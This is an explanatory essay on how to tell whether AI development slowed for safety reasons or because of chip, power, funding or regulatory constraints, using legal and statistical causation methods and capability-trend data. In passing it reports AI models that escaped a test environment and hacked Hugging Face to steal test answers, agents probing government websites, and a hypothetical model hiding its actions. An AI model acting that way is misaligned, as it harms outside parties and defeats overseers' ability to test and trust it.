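# Separating safety-motivated slowdowns in AI development from economic, energy and supply-chain slowdowns

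## Calls to slow AI, and the other things that slow it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023 campaigners, researchers and eventually the heads of some of these companies have called for slower development. They argue that the risks, from cyberattacks to AI systems that escape human control, are growing faster than the means of managing them. Frontier companies also depend on scarce chips, electricity, investors and governments with other priorities. Trouble with any of these can slow development, so people can reasonably disagree about what caused a slowdown.

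A slowdown is development that is slower than it would otherwise have been, even if it still looks fast. "Slowdown" is an older term than "pacing", the favoured word of 2026, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. A slowdown can have any cause. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an early argument for trying to do so, Grace (2022) counted a fall in general funding for AI as one form of slowing down, so under this usage a recession can cause a slowdown, as can a campaign.

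### How a company makes a frontier model

Before training a full-size AI model, researchers train many small ones to compare designs, data mixtures and training methods, and use the results to predict what will work at full size. This takes specialist staff, who are hard to hire, and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. AI systems now do part of the work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

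Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage of training. The company runs a very large body of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. A run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, in data centers with enough power and cooling to run them all, and the company pays for most of this before the model earns anything. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a company may want to finish its security work before the run begins. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic gave this as one reason for starting its next pretraining run at least six weeks late.

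Pretraining alone produces a model that can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In later training, staff give the model examples of good answers and set it tasks in programming, mathematics or office work, and the training process reinforces whatever earns a high score. Much of the work on alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) happens at this stage. It requires chips and the time of specialists who write the tasks and check the grading.

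Testing needs less hardware but more time. Employees and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and a shortage of people who can do this well may delay a model even when chips are available. The tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the alarm that followed inside and outside the companies.

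Once a model is released, every answer it gives customers takes up chips and electricity that the company could have used for experiments or training. The need for official permission has also been most visible at release. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. Earlier stages require permission too, including building permits and a grid connection for a data center and export licences for some chips.

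These stages overlap, and a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI described one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach as a research prototype that it had never meant to sell. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to the pace of development. A company can also slow its research without customers noticing, because the slowdown need not delay a launch. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

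### The calls to slow down

The best-known early call to slow AI is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published nine days later, it explained that the pause would not affect other AI research or existing products.

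On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which drew more than 1,200 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. It does not ask any company to slow down yet.

Amodei did ask for that, on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and proposed three steps:

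- outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, to which Anthropic committed at once
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments

Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that the Hugging Face breach suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents could do. The essay also dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023, arguing that models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra months.

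The replies came the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. "that we need to pace the frontier". Altman also promised access for outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Berkowitz presented Musk as a newcomer to such calls, but the Future of Life Institute lists him among the prominent signatories of the 2023 letter.

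In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, but still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

These executives had concerns besides safety in September. Berkowitz pointed out that data centers were unpopular, that midterm elections were 51 days off, and that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. An earlier report, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), describes Anthropic as a major customer for Musk's data center capacity and quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a bid to concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government,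 and said that failing to do so would expose their calls for a slowdown as "another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks's test is less decisive than it sounds. A company might sincerely want a coordinated slowdown but refuse to slow alone, which is the position the July signatories took. A company might also pass the test by slowing down because it lacks chips, not because it is concerned about safety. Rapid progress doesn't prove that a company isn't holding back, either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. That is awkward for Amodei, but he had written in September that progress would "still seem fast", and a company that doubled its speed might have tripled it if it hadn't held back.

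### What else slows development

Chipmakers may be unable to produce enough chips, or enough of the memory that goes into them. Utilities may take years to connect a new data center to the grid. Investors may tire of the spending, leading a company to train a smaller model than it planned. Governments may hold up models or hardware under laws written for other purposes, such as export controls. Residents may block a data center because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills. The research may be harder than expected, or a large training run may fail and have to start again. Managers may hold back a finished model for commercial reasons, such as strong sales of the current one.

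This kind of slowness can occur without any opposition. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was campaigning against antibiotics, so an observer who attributed the delay to deliberate resistance would have been wrong.

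The causes can also overlap. Grace lists reducing the supply of compute as one way to slow AI on purpose, either by regulating production and trade or by persuading sellers. Someone worried about safety could therefore cause a chip shortage that looks like an ordinary supply problem to a company affected by it. Conversely, a chip shortage can give a company time for safety work it had been putting off.

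### Who needs to know the cause

Campaigners and their funders want to know whether advocacy works. If progress slows in the year after a large campaign because of a memory chip shortage, a funder who credits the campaign will pay for more of the same and get little for it. The opposite mistake is just as serious, because a funder who attributes the whole slowdown to the shortage may drop a campaign that was changing decisions. Campaigners also have a stake in the answer. Nine days after its letter was published, the Future of Life Institute was already citing a UNESCO statement as a sign of the letter's influence. Whether the letter changed what any company did is a separate and harder question.

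The answer to a forecasting question such as "Will a leading AI company pause training before 2028?" depends on what counts as a pause and whether the reason matters. The 2023 letter described a public, verifiable pause of at least six months that covered only the largest training runs. According to Axios, Altman has said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which would count under a looser definition. Amodei's pacing explicitly "does not mean halting", so a company could follow the September plan fully without ever pausing. If the question specifies "for safety reasons", whoever resolves it must also judge the company's motive, and careful people could disagree. Without those words, a company that paused while waiting for a power line would count the same as one that paused for a safety test.

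Governments would have difficulty checking whether a country was keeping an agreement to slow down. A country whose companies cannot get enough chips can promise to slow down without giving anything up, keep the promise while the shortage lasts, and break it when supplies arrive. Inspectors who measured only the speed of progress would report full compliance until then. Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verification and compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators inside a company can see what it is waiting for. The cause of a rival's slowness also affects how much the United States can slow down. Amodei argued in September that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. A Chinese delay caused by a chip shortage gives American companies room for as long as the shortage lasts, while a delay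 caused by shared concern about safety might last longer or open the way to a treaty.

Courts could have to decide why AI companies slowed down in competition cases. US antitrust law can penalize rivals for agreeing to limit output, but not for each producing less because a shared supplier failed to deliver. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefit is demonstrable. Companies that slowed down together for safety therefore have a legal reason to give a different explanation. Shareholders might also sue a listed company that blamed caution for a delay caused by a failed training run. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026.

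The distinction also matters to anyone trying to predict how long a slowdown will last. If a chip shortage is limiting development, the pace should pick up again when the factories catch up, and the date depends on construction schedules and suppliers' order books. A slowdown based on safety concerns lasts until the company fixes the problem, a competitor's progress makes it unwilling to wait, or the people who were worried leave. Amodei has said that Anthropic would postpone its pretraining run further if the security and alignment work required it. If that explanation is accurate, more chips alone should not bring the run forward.

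### Two invented cases

Two imaginary companies, A and B, announce on the same day in March that they will start pretraining their next models ten weeks late so they can improve security. Both start in May, and in the autumn they release models that score about equally well.

Company A had its chips installed and running on 1 March. That week its security team reported that an insider could copy the model weights. The chief executive moved forty engineers onto the problem and rented the idle chips to customers until the engineers had solved it. Without the report, pretraining would have begun in March.

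Company B's security team wrote much the same report, and forty engineers made much the same repairs. But in January a supplier had warned the company that a third of its chips would not arrive until the middle of May, and the run needed every chip. Pretraining would have begun on the same day in May even if nobody had written the report.

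## What it means for safety concern to have caused a slowdown

Companies A and B gave the same explanation for their ten-week delays, and neither was lying. Yet only Company A started later than it would have without the security report. Someone who says that safety concern caused a slowdown may be making any of four claims:

- Safety was the stated reason: the company said in public that it was waiting because of a risk.
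- Safety changed the decision: without the concern, the people in charge would have chosen differently.
- The decision slowed the frontier: the most capable AI systems arrived later because of it.
- Outside advocacy produced the concern: the people in charge would have worried less if campaigners and other critics had left them alone.

Readers can check a developer's stated reason for a slowdown in its announcement, but the announcement doesn't prove that this reason caused the slowdown. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some of its training and had given safety as the purpose. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quoted an internet user who wondered whether other labs would now blame safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders would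 struggle to tell whether safety concern or a training problem had caused a pause.

A safety concern changed a decision if the managers would have decided differently without it. US courts apply a similar test when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful motive for a dismissal, asking whether the employer would have dismissed the employee anyway. A safety concern can also change a decision without appearing in any announcement, for example because announcing it could create an antitrust risk.

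Safety concern can change a company's decision without slowing the frontier. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so nobody could have measured the pause's effect that month. A company may lose little time if its staff spend the pause on experiments they would have needed anyway. If the pausing company is in third place, the frontier may not slow at all, because the leader is still training.

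As for advocacy, Company A's concern came from its own security team, and no campaigner had anything to do with it.

### From advocacy to slower progress

The claims about decisions, progress and advocacy form a chain. Accidents and shortages act on it from outside:

```
        accident
       /        \
      v          v
advocacy ---> concern ---> decision ---> slower frontier
                              ^             ^
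                               \           /
                               chip shortage
```

An accident can frighten a company's managers into slowing development and also give campaigners a reason to demand a slowdown. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder, because it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can make them look causally linked. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI stopped training in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down. The incidents gave OpenAI a reason to pause and its critics a reason to press for one, so the pressure and the pause could have occurred together even if OpenAI had ignored every critic. Crediting the critics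 would require evidence that OpenAI would have carried on training after the same incidents if nobody outside had complained.

Advocacy could still have contributed earlier. A company may have a team that looks for such incidents because campaigners spent years asking for one, and managers who have heard the warnings may see an accident as a sign of danger where others would see a software bug. In that case, both the accident and the advocacy were necessary for the pause. Concern can also come from inside the company. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* traced the August pause to the Hugging Face breach and to tests suggesting that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities.

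A chip shortage delays a training run directly and also reduces what the developer loses by waiting. Managers who would normally overrule their security team's request for a delay may agree to it when half the chips are missing anyway. Their choice is still a real safety decision, but the shortage helped to cause it.

Each step in a causal chain can cause the next without the first causing the last. For example, an advocacy campaign can cause concern, and that concern can cause a pause, but the campaign causes no slowdown if the company makes up the lost weeks before it finishes its next model. Showing that advocacy slowed progress therefore requires evidence about the whole chain as well as each step.

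### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, a defendant's act was a cause of the victim's harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The security report was therefore a but-for cause of the delay at Company A but not at Company B.

The encyclopedia describes four problems with this test, all of which arise with AI slowdowns. One is the difficulty of proof. If someone destroys the life preserver on a tug and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns, a court applying the test must guess whether anybody would have thrown the life preserver in time and far enough. Deciding whether a chief executive would have gone ahead if nobody had objected requires the same sort of guess.

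The test also doesn't specify what should replace the thing removed. "Company A without the safety concern" could be a company whose security team never noticed the weakness, or one whose managers read the report and did nothing. In both cases the run starts in March. It could also be a company that spent its money on engineers instead of a security team, and that company might have been ready in January. The delay due to safety is ten weeks in the first two cases and about four months in the third. The simplest remedy is to say exactly what is being removed and to change as little else as possible.

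The but-for test can also attribute too much delay to safety concern when a coincidence is involved. Suppose a company spends one extra week on security checks, so its run is still going when a fire destroys the data center's electrical substation. The repairs take three months. Without the checks, the run would have finished before the fire, so under the but-for test the checks caused the whole three months. Few people would call more than the first week a safety slowdown.

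### Causes that were not necessary

The but-for test can also leave out too much. If Company B's repairs needed the full ten weeks, the repairs and the missing chips were each enough to delay the run until May. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Removing either one would leave the delay in place, so under the test neither caused it, even though something must have. The usual legal example is a pair of fires that merge and burn down a building, when either fire would have done so alone. Ferey and Dehez (2016) point out in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* that strict use of the test would exonerate both of the people who lit them.

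Some lawyers try to fix the test by describing the harm more precisely, asking whether it would have happened at the same time and in the same way. This often helps with slowdowns. If Company B's chips had arrived on 8 May and its repairs had finished on 15 May, the safety concern would account for one week of delay. But a more precise description doesn't help when both obstacles clear on the same day, and with too much detail, almost everything that happened at Company B that spring becomes a cause of the run starting exactly as it did.

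Pre-emption differs from overdetermination because one cause produces the effect before the other can. In the legal version, the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives. Most people think that the first fire destroyed the house and the second didn't, but by the but-for test, neither did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about pre-emption led David Lewis to revise his counterfactual theory of causation, the best known of its kind, fairly radically.

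Suppose testers at Company C find on a Monday that its newest model has been hiding some of its actions, and the chief executive cancels the training run planned for June. On Thursday, a supplier reports that the chips for June will be late. The testers' finding caused the cancellation, and news of the shortage came too late to affect that decision. But the absence of a run can last for months, and its causes can change over that time. In June the absence is overdetermined, because the safety concern and the shortage were each enough to prevent a run. If the company solves the hidden-actions problem by 1 July but waits for chips until 1 August, the shortage alone causes July's delay.

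Settling a case of pre-emption requires a fact that would have been different if the other candidate had been the actual cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) applies this requirement to causal models, which must contain a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. For Company C, that variable could be the date somebody removed the June run from the training schedule.

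The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test deals with both kinds of case. The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from earlier work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An event counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of things that actually happened and that were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that event. At Company B, one such set contains the security report, the managers' refusal to train before the repairs were complete, and the ten weeks that the repairs took. Together these were enough to delay the run, but they would not have been enough without the report. Another such set contains the late chips and the fact that the run needed every chip. Both the safety concern and the chip shortage were therefore causes of the delay.

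NESS also works where no single factor was necessary or sufficient. Suppose a board postpones a training run whenever at least two of its three directors object. One objects on safety grounds, one because of the electricity bill and one because investors are nervous. The run would still have been postponed if any one of them had changed sides, and none could have postponed it alone. But the safety and electricity votes were enough together, and the electricity vote was not enough by itself, so the safety vote was a cause. By the same reasoning, so were the other two.

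*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) criticizes the test for leaving "sufficient" undefined. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) explains Wright's answer, which is that the set must produce the outcome through a causal law and not merely allow someone to deduce it. For example, a reader can deduce from a truthful post saying "we will not train until May" that the run will be late, but the post doesn't cause the delay. Beckers writes the causal laws as equations. In the equation for Company B, the run would be late if the repairs were unfinished or the chips were missing. Beckers also adds a counterfactual condition that a cause must make a difference in at least some alternative scenario, which makes the definition a compromise between Wright's approach and the but-for tradition.

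Passing the NESS test doesn't show that anyone would have been better or worse off without the cause. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test identifies causes correctly only when there is no overdetermination, and that whether the harm would have happened anyway belongs to a separate discussion of how far to hold someone responsible. At Company B, then, the safety concern was a cause of the delay but did not make it any longer. Campaigners and sceptics can each quote one of these findings accurately while leaving out the other.

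### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Outside invented cases, nobody knows for certain what would have happened without the concern. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two quantities for this situation. Applied to a late training run, they are:

- The probability of necessity: given that the company was concerned and the run was late, the chance that the run would have been on time without the concern.
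- The probability of sufficiency: given that the company was not concerned and the run was on time, the chance that the run would have been late with the concern.

Let p₁ be the share of runs that start late at companies with a serious safety concern, and p₀ the share at companies without one. Under two assumptions, these shares are all that one needs:

Probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Probability of sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

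The first assumption is exogeneity, or no confounding. Companies with and without the safety concern must be equally likely to be delayed for other reasons, as if the concern had been assigned at random. The second is monotonicity, which means that the concern never causes a run to start on time when it would otherwise have been late.

Suppose that chips are short, and that a run starts late with probability 0.9 if the company has a safety concern and 0.6 if it doesn't. Out of 100 such companies, 60 would be late with or without the concern, 30 would be late only with it, and 10 would be on time either way. If all 100 have the concern, 90 are late, and 30 of those would have been on time without it, so the probability of necessity is 30/90, or 1/3. If none has the concern, 40 are on time, and it would have delayed 30 of those, so the probability of sufficiency is 30/40, or 3/4.

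So the concern probably didn't make the difference in any particular delay, yet it would probably delay a company that was otherwise on schedule. The probability of necessity is the right measure for explaining a delay that has already happened, while a campaigner choosing which company to approach next should care more about the probability of sufficiency. Both depend on the shortage as well as on the concern. If chips became easier to get, and the probability of a late start fell to 0.3 without the concern but stayed at 0.9 with it, the probability of necessity would rise to 2/3 even though managers were no more worried than before.

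Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone liable for a disease only if the exposure at least doubled the risk of it, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above one half. The safety concern in the example would not meet this standard, because it raises the risk of delay by only half, from 0.6 to 0.9.

Both assumptions can fail. Monotonicity fails if a worried company shrinks its training run to make it easier to monitor, and the smaller run then fits on the chips it already has. Without monotonicity, the same frequencies are compatible with anywhere from 30 to 40 companies being late only because of the concern. Necessity is then between 1/3 and 4/9, and sufficiency between 3/4 and 1.

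A failure of exogeneity can cause a larger error. A big jump in capability may worry a company and also lead it to plan a larger run that needs more chips. Suppose that, for this reason, concerned companies would have been late 75% of the time even without the concern, instead of 60%. Then 75 of every 90 late runs at concerned companies would have been late anyway, and the probability of necessity falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The observed frequencies are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which figure is right.

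Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, question a more basic assumption behind the count of 100 companies: that each company's circumstances fix in advance whether it would be late with the concern and whether it would be late without it. If delays are partly a matter of pure chance, these outcomes may not be fixed. Removing the concern would then mean a new random draw, with a 0.4 chance of an on-time start whatever happened the first time. When there are no hidden common causes, this makes the probability of necessity 0.4 and the probability of sufficiency 0.9. Both figures fall within the ranges that hold without monotonicity, so in that sense the disagreement is small. Still, giving the probability of necessity as "33%" would be more precise than the frequencies can support.

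### Dividing a delay between its causes

When the causes of a delay interact, there is no single correct measure of how much each contributed. Suppose that a chip shortage alone would delay a model by three months and a safety pause alone by two. If the company does its safety work while it waits for chips, the total delay is three months. Adding the separate delays gives five months, two more than the actual delay. Another method is to measure how much each cause added to the other. The pause added nothing, because the delay would still be three months without it. The shortage added one month, because the delay would be two months without it. This method leaves two of the three months unassigned.

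Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that have several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease attributed to different exposures can add up to more than 100%. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) remove ten risk factors for stroke from a simulated population one at a time. A factor's apparent effect depends on which others they have already removed, so they average it over many orders of removal.

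The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, uses the same averaging. With two causes there are only two orders:

| Order in which the causes are added | Months added by the shortage | Months added by the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage first | 3 | 0 |
| Pause first | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The shortage accounts for two months of the slowdown and the pause for one. Either could have caused two of the three months, so they split those equally. Only the shortage could have caused the third month, so the shortage accounts for all of it.

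*Shapley values* (2019), an essay for charity funders that recommends the method, lists the properties that together set it apart. The shares add up to the total, causes that play the same role get equal shares, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the order in which the causes arrived doesn't matter. In the essay's example, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for inventing calculus, whereas a but-for calculation gives them none, because each would have invented it without the other. Ferey and Dehez conclude that, in law, a cause can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it.

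But a Shapley share doesn't predict how much time removing a cause would have saved. The pause's share is one month, yet cancelling the pause would have saved no time. Ending the shortage, whose share is two months, would have saved one. A funder who paid for a campaign that led to the pause and reported "one month of delay achieved" would be describing a fair share of the credit, even though the campaign didn't lengthen the delay.

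The split also depends on how one counts the causes. Suppose the shortage was two shortages, of memory and of electricity, and each alone would have caused a three-month delay. With three causes, the pause's share drops from one month to two-thirds of a month, even though the pause and the total delay are unchanged. An analyst can therefore shrink the role of safety by dividing the other causes more finely, or enlarge it by lumping them together. The causes also need not be weighted equally. Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) uses a weighted version that allows for differences in legal responsibility.

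Removing one cause can also change another, as Ferguson and colleagues note about diet and blood pressure. With plenty of chips, the company might have built a more capable model, found more dangerous behaviour in it and paused for longer than two months. The figure of two months for the pause alone would then be wrong, and so would every division based on it.

### Does motive matter?

None of these methods counts sincerity in itself. One view is that motive matters anyway, because it predicts what happens when the shortage ends. Suppose Company B's chips unexpectedly arrive in early April. If its managers meant what they said, they will wait until the repairs are finished to start the run, but if they were using security as an excuse, they will start it in April. Until the chips arrived, the two versions of the company would have looked the same from outside, and the but-for test would have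 given the same result for both. OpenAI made a prediction of this kind in September. Condon quotes the company as saying that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. A company that is sincere about this should sometimes pause when chips are plentiful.

The opposing view is that only the counterfactual matters. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, wrote in a passage that *cooperative or competitive altruism and antisocial* quotes to criticize some uses of the idea: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". MacAskill measures an action by the difference between what followed and what would have happened anyway. A month's delay gives safety researchers the same extra time whether safety concern or a late delivery caused it. By this standard,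 Company B's concern achieved nothing, and a funder should look for companies where such concern would change the outcome.

This view gives odd results when several groups do the same thing. If ten campaigns were each enough to persuade a company to pause, the pause would still have happened without any single one of them, and a funder who judged them one at a time would pay for none. The funder can also ask what would have happened if none of the ten had run, so the example doesn't refute the view. But someone has to decide which causes to remove together, and that decision can matter more than the calculation that follows.

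Both views rely on counterfactuals, and the disagreement is largely about which one matters. Saying that a motive predicts behaviour is a claim about what the company would do if chips were plentiful. A funder judging a completed campaign needs to know what would have happened without the safety concern, and should give little weight to a sincere concern that did not delay development. The same concern may still be the best evidence available to a forecaster, who needs to know what the company would do if the chip shortage ended.

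Even then, "safety concern" is too broad a label to predict much from. Managers who fear that their model will escape control have a reason to wait until the tests improve, while those who fear a hostile hearing in Congress have a reason to wait until it is over. Both companies would cite safety, and both might have gone ahead without the concern, but they could resume training months apart.

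## Finding out whether development slowed, and where

The methods for assigning causes all depend on there being a slowdown to explain, which is often in doubt. Nobody can measure the pace of AI development directly, so analysts track chips, training runs, test scores and releases. Any of these can slow down while the others speed up.

### Measures of progress

Many of the figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold a year in 2023. The figure covers chips for every purpose, including answering customers, so it is better evidence of how fast development could go than of how fast it is going. Better software can also make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*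 reported in November that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power behind it had grown 2.6 times.

The compute used to train a single frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The dashboard gives no margin of error for this rate or for chip sales. Companies can increase training compute faster than chip sales grow by putting a larger share of their chips into each run or training for longer, but they can't do so forever. Slower growth in training compute therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone chose to slow down.

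The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among earlier models the rate was 6 points a year. The 14-point rate comes from a straight line fitted to just 13 models, each of which held the record on its release. Their scatter around the line implies a margin of about one point a year either way, before allowing for errors in the scores. Those errors can be large. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores can also change after a model's release. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166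 points in September and had raised that to 169 by November.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time of this horizon since 2023 as about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158, as of October 2026. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 197 days for the whole period since 2019.

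The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it. METR later warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of the earlier data, found that a systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the growth rate.

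Release dates are the easiest measure to collect. On Epoch AI's list, the gaps between the 13 record-holding models average 53 days and range from 16 to 104. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, far longer than any model since. Shorter gaps don't prove faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro took the record from o3 after eight weeks, by less than half a point.

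### What a six-week delay looks like

At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points (14 × 6/52). When Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced a new model on 9 November, Epoch AI's record rose from 169 to 174, equal to more than four months of progress at that rate. Even the change in GPT-6 Astra's score between September and November was almost twice the effect of a six-week delay.

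Epoch AI also publishes a range within which it expects 90% of new record-holders to fall. For 12 November the middle of the range was 168.0 and the bottom was 164.5. A model would have to score 3.5 points below the trend to look unusual, which corresponds to a delay of about thirteen weeks. A company could therefore delay a model by six weeks, and slow the frontier by six weeks, without visibly affecting the index. Critics who cite an unbroken trend as proof that a short pause achieved nothing are therefore drawing a conclusion that the data can't support.

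The cost in points also depends on how the company resumes. If it stops for six weeks and then continues at its old rate, it stays 1.6 points behind where it would have been. If it instead improves its models 10% more slowly, it loses almost nothing at first, but the gap keeps growing:

| Time since the change | Gap after a six-week stop | Gap with growth 10% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
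| 6 months | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 1 year | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 2 years | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |

A pause is meant to work in the first way and pacing in the second. After a year the gaps are almost the same, so someone who checks only then could mistake the pause for mild pacing.

### Testing for a break in the trend

An analyst who suspects a change of pace can fit one straight line to the whole period, and then fit two lines whose slopes can differ. The two lines will always fit past data at least as well because they are more flexible, so a fair test has to compare the two approaches on data used for neither fit.

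Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied such a test to four measures. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used each to predict later scores, then added one more observation and repeated this. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, and removed observations to check whether the same curve still came first. On three measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models did best, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

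This test is better suited to detecting acceleration than slowdowns, since five of the eight curves can only bend upwards. It can also miss a slowdown if the data include only record-setting models, because a plateau then adds no observations and the trend line stays the same even though progress may be slowing. To avoid this, Epoch AI also ran the test on a daily series that carries the latest record forward until a new one replaces it.

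The small number of releases is harder to work around. Seven models set ECI records in 2025. Suppose new record-holders keep arriving at that rate and scatter around the trend as the last 13 did, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, but progress suddenly halves from 14 points a year to 7. After six months there would be about four new record-holders, and a standard comparison of the old and new slopes would have only an even chance of detecting the change at the 95% level. After a year, the comparison would almost certainly detect it. If progress had slowed by only a fifth, however, the comparison would still miss the change more often than not after a year. The real odds are probably worse, because these calculations assume every score is exact.

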